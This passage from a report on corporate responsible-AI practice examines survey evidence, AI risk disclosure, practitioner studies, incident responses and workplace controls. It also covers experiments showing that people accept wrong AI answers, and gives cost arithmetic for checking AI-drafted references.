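The report is reasonable evidence that managers express more confidence in AI than their spending on safeguards suggests. It cannot show that their confidence is misplaced, because nobody tested the AI systems. A firm that uses AI only to sort invoices might have good reason to trust it fully and spend nothing on explainability. The 40% figure also depends on what each respondent counted as an investment.

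Claims about cause and effect need even more caution. Infosys states that good practice cuts the cost of incidents by 39%. McKinsey found that firms spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had raised their profits, and called this spending a "key enabler" of lasting value. But large, profitable firms can afford more AI and more governance. To separate the effects, a researcher would need to compare similar firms before and after some of them increased their spending.

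Vendor surveys are more useful for trends, if the sponsor asks similar groups the same question each time. Results that do not suit the sponsor also deserve some extra weight. For example, a consultancy that advises on AI risk gains little from reporting that only 8% of firms had an incident and that the share did not rise.

### Would compulsory disclosure help?

Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small common set of AI risks. Each company would add the risks to which its sector is most vulnerable and those it is responsible for addressing as a developer or deployer. It would also have to state which measure addresses which risk. A large bank, for example, would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks because of its size and on AI fraud because of its sector.

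The researchers use climate reporting as their model, which began as scattered voluntary statements. A 2021 study cited in the paper found that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors.

Cybersecurity is a less encouraging precedent. US companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures got better. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so readers can compare companies. A rule that only required companies to acknowledge hallucinations would probably lead hundreds more of them to write much the same sentence as the one in Hilton's report.

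A few companies already publish more useful disclosures that name a risk, a measure against it and the result. Microsoft reported that a model it tested inferred sensitive attributes, such as a speaker's country of origin, from people's voices in 27% of test prompts. A standing instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. A deployer could similarly publish the share of serious errors that remained in a sample of its assistant's work after staff review. Companies would need a shared definition of a serious error to compare their figures, and the first to publish might look worse than competitors that had never measured their own errors.

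## What companies do in practice and how well human checking works

Researchers usually study what companies do about responsible AI by interviewing the employees who do the work, because surveys and annual reports record what companies say they do. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of these employees and found progress but also shortages of training, time and authority. The last safeguard is often an employee who reads the AI's output before using it, and experiments suggest that people in this position miss many errors.

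### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. In the earlier ones, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and teams often discovered biased models by accident or after a public complaint. Studies from about 2023 onward describe jobs such as AI ethics specialist, along with in-house testing procedures, oversight committees and internal audits. Some employees' performance targets now include documenting how a model behaves.

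Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, so some of the change may come from who took part. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

The problems have persisted throughout the period. More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack expertise, and more than 120 report that companies prioritize building products over responsible AI. People without training can misuse good tools. For example, some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify their model. Over 100 papers say that tools and guidelines are too abstract for daily work. Start-ups have the most trouble finding time and money for responsible AI.

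The review has several limits:

- 106 of the papers used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so they show what practitioners believe about a process better than whether it reduces harm.
- Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The review gives two conflicting figures for the share with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another.
- Most of the studies concern older predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants. Few concern generative AI, and the search ended in August 2025.

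Most participants also helped to develop AI systems, so the findings say less about an accounting firm that subscribes to an assistant.

### Decoupling policy from practice

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described *decoupling*, in which organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while other pressures shape the daily work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

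Later researchers distinguished *policy-practice* decoupling, in which people mostly ignore a policy, from *means-ends* decoupling, in which they follow it but it does little to achieve its purpose. If a firm requires staff to check every AI draft and nobody does, that is policy-practice decoupling. It is means-ends decoupling if everybody opens each draft and ticks a box but misses most of the errors.

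Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They found that people hired to promote responsible AI had little power, roughly as expected if companies decouple it from product development. Coworkers were friendly, but few ethics workers could require anyone to change a product. Product managers controlled the schedule and resources, and they worked towards launch dates and targets such as revenue or monthly users. To justify a delay, ethics workers had to show in numbers that a harm would cost more than preventing it, which they could rarely do. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

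Without a formal process that could stop a harmful launch, individuals had to object themselves and take the personal risk. One participant left his company because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Others said the pressure fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

These interviews are good evidence of decoupling at the companies studied, but the sample is small and may be unusual. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Ethics workers may also blame their managers for rejecting advice that was impractical. Some of their advice did change products, especially when they joined a project at the design stage. Ali and colleagues therefore consider "ethics washing" too simple a description.

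Evidence also suggests that formal roles and expected regulation can change practice. Early studies in the review by Deng and colleagues often mention decoupling, while recent ones describe compulsory checklists and risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment. Practitioners say regulation helps even before it takes effect, because managers who resist an ethical argument may respond to a legal risk. If so, the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules to December 2027 may have removed some useful pressure.

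More formal rules could also replace one kind of decoupling with the other. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI with the growth of human resources departments after the US passed anti-discrimination laws. Courts treated firms' new procedures as evidence of diligence, even where their practices had not changed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

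### How organisations respond to incidents

What companies do is easier to observe after something has gone wrong, because journalists report the response. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three databases. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the actions organisations took, and it identified actions in 6,893 articles. For example, an article about disturbing videos in YouTube's app for children mentioned an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and tighter enforcement of the rules.

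The researchers then sorted the actions using a list of measures that a group at MIT had compiled from 13 published frameworks. About 40% of the labels (9,629 of 23,994) fell into nine subcategories that the researchers had to add to the MIT list, including switching off a feature, lawsuits, compensation and denial. The framework-based list therefore left out much of what organisations do under public pressure.

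Despite its title, the paper records what organisations did and does not measure whether it worked. It counts denying responsibility as a response, along with repairing the fault. To measure effectiveness, researchers would have to follow similar systems after different responses and count how often each failure recurred. News coverage also distorts the frequencies, because lawsuits are more likely to be reported than decisions to give reviewers more time. The number of subcategories grew from 23 to 32, or by 39%. The paper describes its new labels as a 67% expansion, a figure it gets by dividing the number of labels in new subcategories by the number in old ones.

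### Seven workplace controls

A company that uses an AI assistant can choose from several ordinary controls, and each one leaves some errors untouched.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-tool list | Confidential text going to an unsuitable outside service | False statements from approved tools |
| Usage policy | Use of the assistant for forbidden tasks | Errors in permitted tasks |
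| Training | Misplaced trust in areas where the tool often fails | Errors that look right to a trained reader |
| Retrieval from company documents | Answers based on missing or outdated knowledge | Errors in the documents, and misreadings of them |
| Logging | Repetition of an error that someone has traced | The first occurrence |
| Automated citation check | Invented references | Real references that do not support the claim |
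| Human review | Any error that the reviewer recognises | Errors the reviewer lacks the time, knowledge or attention to find |

A list of approved tools works only if staff follow it, and many employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues admitted breaking their employer's AI policies. A list is therefore likely to work better if the approved tools are good enough that staff have little reason to use others.

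Most firms in the AI Index survey had a responsible-AI policy, but a policy can be too vague to affect anyone's work. Sullivan & Cromwell had comprehensive policies when it filed a motion with invented citations. A rule like "Open every cited case before filing" is probably more useful than "use AI responsibly", because employees know what to do and a manager can check whether they did it.

The evidence on training favours specific advice over general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong answers from AI. A warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, describing where the AI tended to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. An employer could, for instance, tell staff that its assistant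 often confuses the British and Irish versions of a policy.

Retrieval is limited by the quality of the documents it draws on, but it can also make human review easier. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. A likely reason is that readers can check a source, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete.

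Logs help people trace an error afterwards, as in the Pinsent Masons case. They could also show that an employee approved work without properly checking it, for example if the employee approved a ten-page report eight seconds after opening it.

Software can look up a reference in a database within seconds, so it is well suited to finding invented cases but not real ones that are misused. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found a similar pattern among students, who could easily check whether a reference existed but often missed flawed reasoning.

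Automated checks can also give false reassurance. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks all passed during most of its silent failures. Having a person look at the product as a user would was the most productive way to find these failures, and the team made this a weekly half-hour exercise. This comparison between human and automated checking covers only one system and is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges, because it studied failures that the tests had missed. The team later had a language model review the system's output each day. The model found a real fabrication, but it had bugs of its own and once hallucinated a fault.

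### How many people check AI output

Many organisations depend on human review, perhaps because it can in principle catch any kind of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

Survey results differ on how often ordinary users check AI output. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites two surveys with much less encouraging results. In one by the consultancy EY, fewer than one in three users verified AI content. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of employees relied on output without checking it, and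 over half reported mistakes at work as a result.

These figures could all be roughly right, because someone who checks half of an assistant's answers checks "some of the time" but also relies on unchecked output. The share of risky outputs that somebody checks matters more to an employer, but none of these surveys measured it. People may also overstate how much they check, because saying they check makes them look responsible.

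Checking is only one step in avoiding an error. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish *scepticism* (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), *verification* (comparing it with another source) and *reliance* (acting on it). An employee who doubts a figure may have no time to look it up, or may check it against an old file and wrongly confirm it. Nearly all the experiments in their review measured reliance, and few measured scepticism or verification. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people accept wrong answers than of why they do so.

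### Experiments on overreliance

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI system's output when you should have rejected it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

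In the first of three experiments, 359 people each answered seven puzzles. Two-thirds could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and to give confident wrong answers to others. Participants with access consulted it about half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
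|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the assistant were also nearly 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The results are less damning for the assistant than they first appear. If it is right with probability *p*, the average score of people who have access to it is:

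**71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*)**

The average score with the assistant exceeds the 45.8% that people scored alone whenever *p*, the share of the assistant's answers that are correct, is above about 36%. Even an assistant that was wrong half the time therefore raised the average score slightly, to about 51%. People can rely on a tool too much and still do better with it than without it. However, some people who would have solved a puzzle alone got it wrong after consulting the assistant, which the average score does not show.

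In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered half of 450 participants a small payment for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Among people who consulted the assistant, the share of its wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they still accepted more than half. An office would struggle to copy this method because employees rarely find out straight away whether a sentence in a report was true.

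Experts also rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

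| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but wrong suggestions cut even the most experienced group's accuracy by almost half. Rating a mammogram takes more judgement than checking whether a court case exists, so a lawyer who looks up each citation should do much better than the mammogram readers did.

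*EduPanel* (2026) is closer to office review because its participants judged the output of language models. The researchers planted errors among the AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts who checked the ratings caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

In all three studies, the AI was wrong far more often than a good assistant is on routine work, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than most employees have. But the puzzles had tempting wrong answers, and participants had less at stake than a lawyer who signs a court filing. The studies are good evidence that overreliance is common and can be large, but their percentages should not be applied directly to an office.

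### What it costs to check 30 references

Suppose an employee needs a briefing with 30 references. Writing it without AI takes 120 minutes, and an AI assistant produces a draft in 20. Opening each source and confirming that it supports the text takes three minutes, or 90 minutes for all 30. Drafting and checking therefore take 110 minutes, only ten fewer than writing without AI. If each check took longer than three minutes and 20 seconds, using the assistant would be slower.

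The employee therefore has a strong temptation to skip the checks and save 100 minutes. The risk depends on the error rate. If each reference independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that the draft contains at least one false reference is:

**1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%**

With an error rate of 0.5%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%.

A compromise is to check ten references at random and go through the other 20 only if one of the ten is false.

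| Checking | Average time at 5% | False reference remains at 5% | Average time at 0.5% | False reference remains at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 79% | 0 minutes | 14% |
| Ten, then the rest if any is false | 54 minutes | 38% | 33 minutes | 9% |
| All 30 | 90 minutes | 0% | 90 minutes | 0% |

(The table assumes that errors are independent and that the employee never misses one.)

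The sample saves time but is a weak safeguard for one document. At the lower error rate, half an hour of work reduces the risk only from 14% to 9%. Samples are more useful for estimating an assistant's error rate across hundreds of documents. One invented case in a court filing can bring a fine, so the lawyer still has to open every reference.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

A lower error rate makes each unchecked document safer, but it also means that checkers find fewer errors per hour. At a 5% error rate, an employee who spends three minutes on each reference finds a false one about once an hour. At 0.5%, finding one takes about ten hours. If the employee's time costs £40 an hour, the cost of finding one false reference rises from £40 to £400. That is still a small expense for a court filing, but it is hard to justify for an internal reading list.

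Employers also have to motivate reviewers. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. For example, a reviewer who finds one error an hour might work carefully for a bonus of £10 per error. If errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to rise to £100 to reward an hour of attention equally. An employer may reasonably accept some errors instead, or even prefer a less reliable assistant that keeps people alert.

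An experiment with recruiters supports the same conclusion. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people put in less effort as the AI they work with improves. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and improved with practice.

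Better pay would not solve the whole problem, because attention also has limits. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research in which people became worse at detecting a signal as it became rarer and as they watched for longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying very accurate output can cost more, because inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. It adds that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount.

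False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose that reviewers catch 44% of errors and wrongly object to 10% of correct items, like the experts in the teaching study. Among 1,000 items with a 5% error rate, they would raise 22 correct objections and 95 false ones. With a 0.5% error rate, they would raise about two correct objections and 100 false ones. Only about one objection in 46 would then identify a real error, and a colleague who investigated them might soon stop.

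Less careful checking can cancel out the benefit of a better model, mainly at firms that used to check carefully. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and everyone stops checking, finished documents will still contain fewer errors unless reviewers previously caught more than 90% of them. A firm whose reviewers caught half would end up with far fewer errors. At a firm whose reviewers caught 95%, the share of documents with a false reference would double, from about 7% to 14%.

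### Making human review more effective

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Cachon's view that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve the results. In the briefing example, suppose software confirms that each source exists and opens it at the relevant passage, cutting the employee's check from three minutes to one per reference. Checking all 30 references would then take 30 minutes, and the assistant would save 70 minutes instead of ten.

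Making AI answers easier to check may also make people less willing to accept wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. This is unfortunate because errors in such output are also less likely to be found later.

Employers can also have people focus their checks on the outputs most likely to be wrong or harmful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other only 29.6%, plausibly because the second gave better signals about which outputs were doubtful. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed a large difference in labour costs.

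Sending only the doubtful cases to a person will miss many errors if an assistant's confidence is as high for false statements as for true ones. A firm could guard against this by also reviewing a small random sample of the high-confidence answers.

Firms can test their reviewers as researchers do, by planting a few known errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. A reviewer who knows that some drafts contain planted errors has a reason to keep looking, and the firm can give immediate feedback because it knows the right answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback and payment together more than doubled how often participants rejected wrong answers, though the effect may not be as large in an office. Before sending out a document, the firm would need to check it against a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewer missed.
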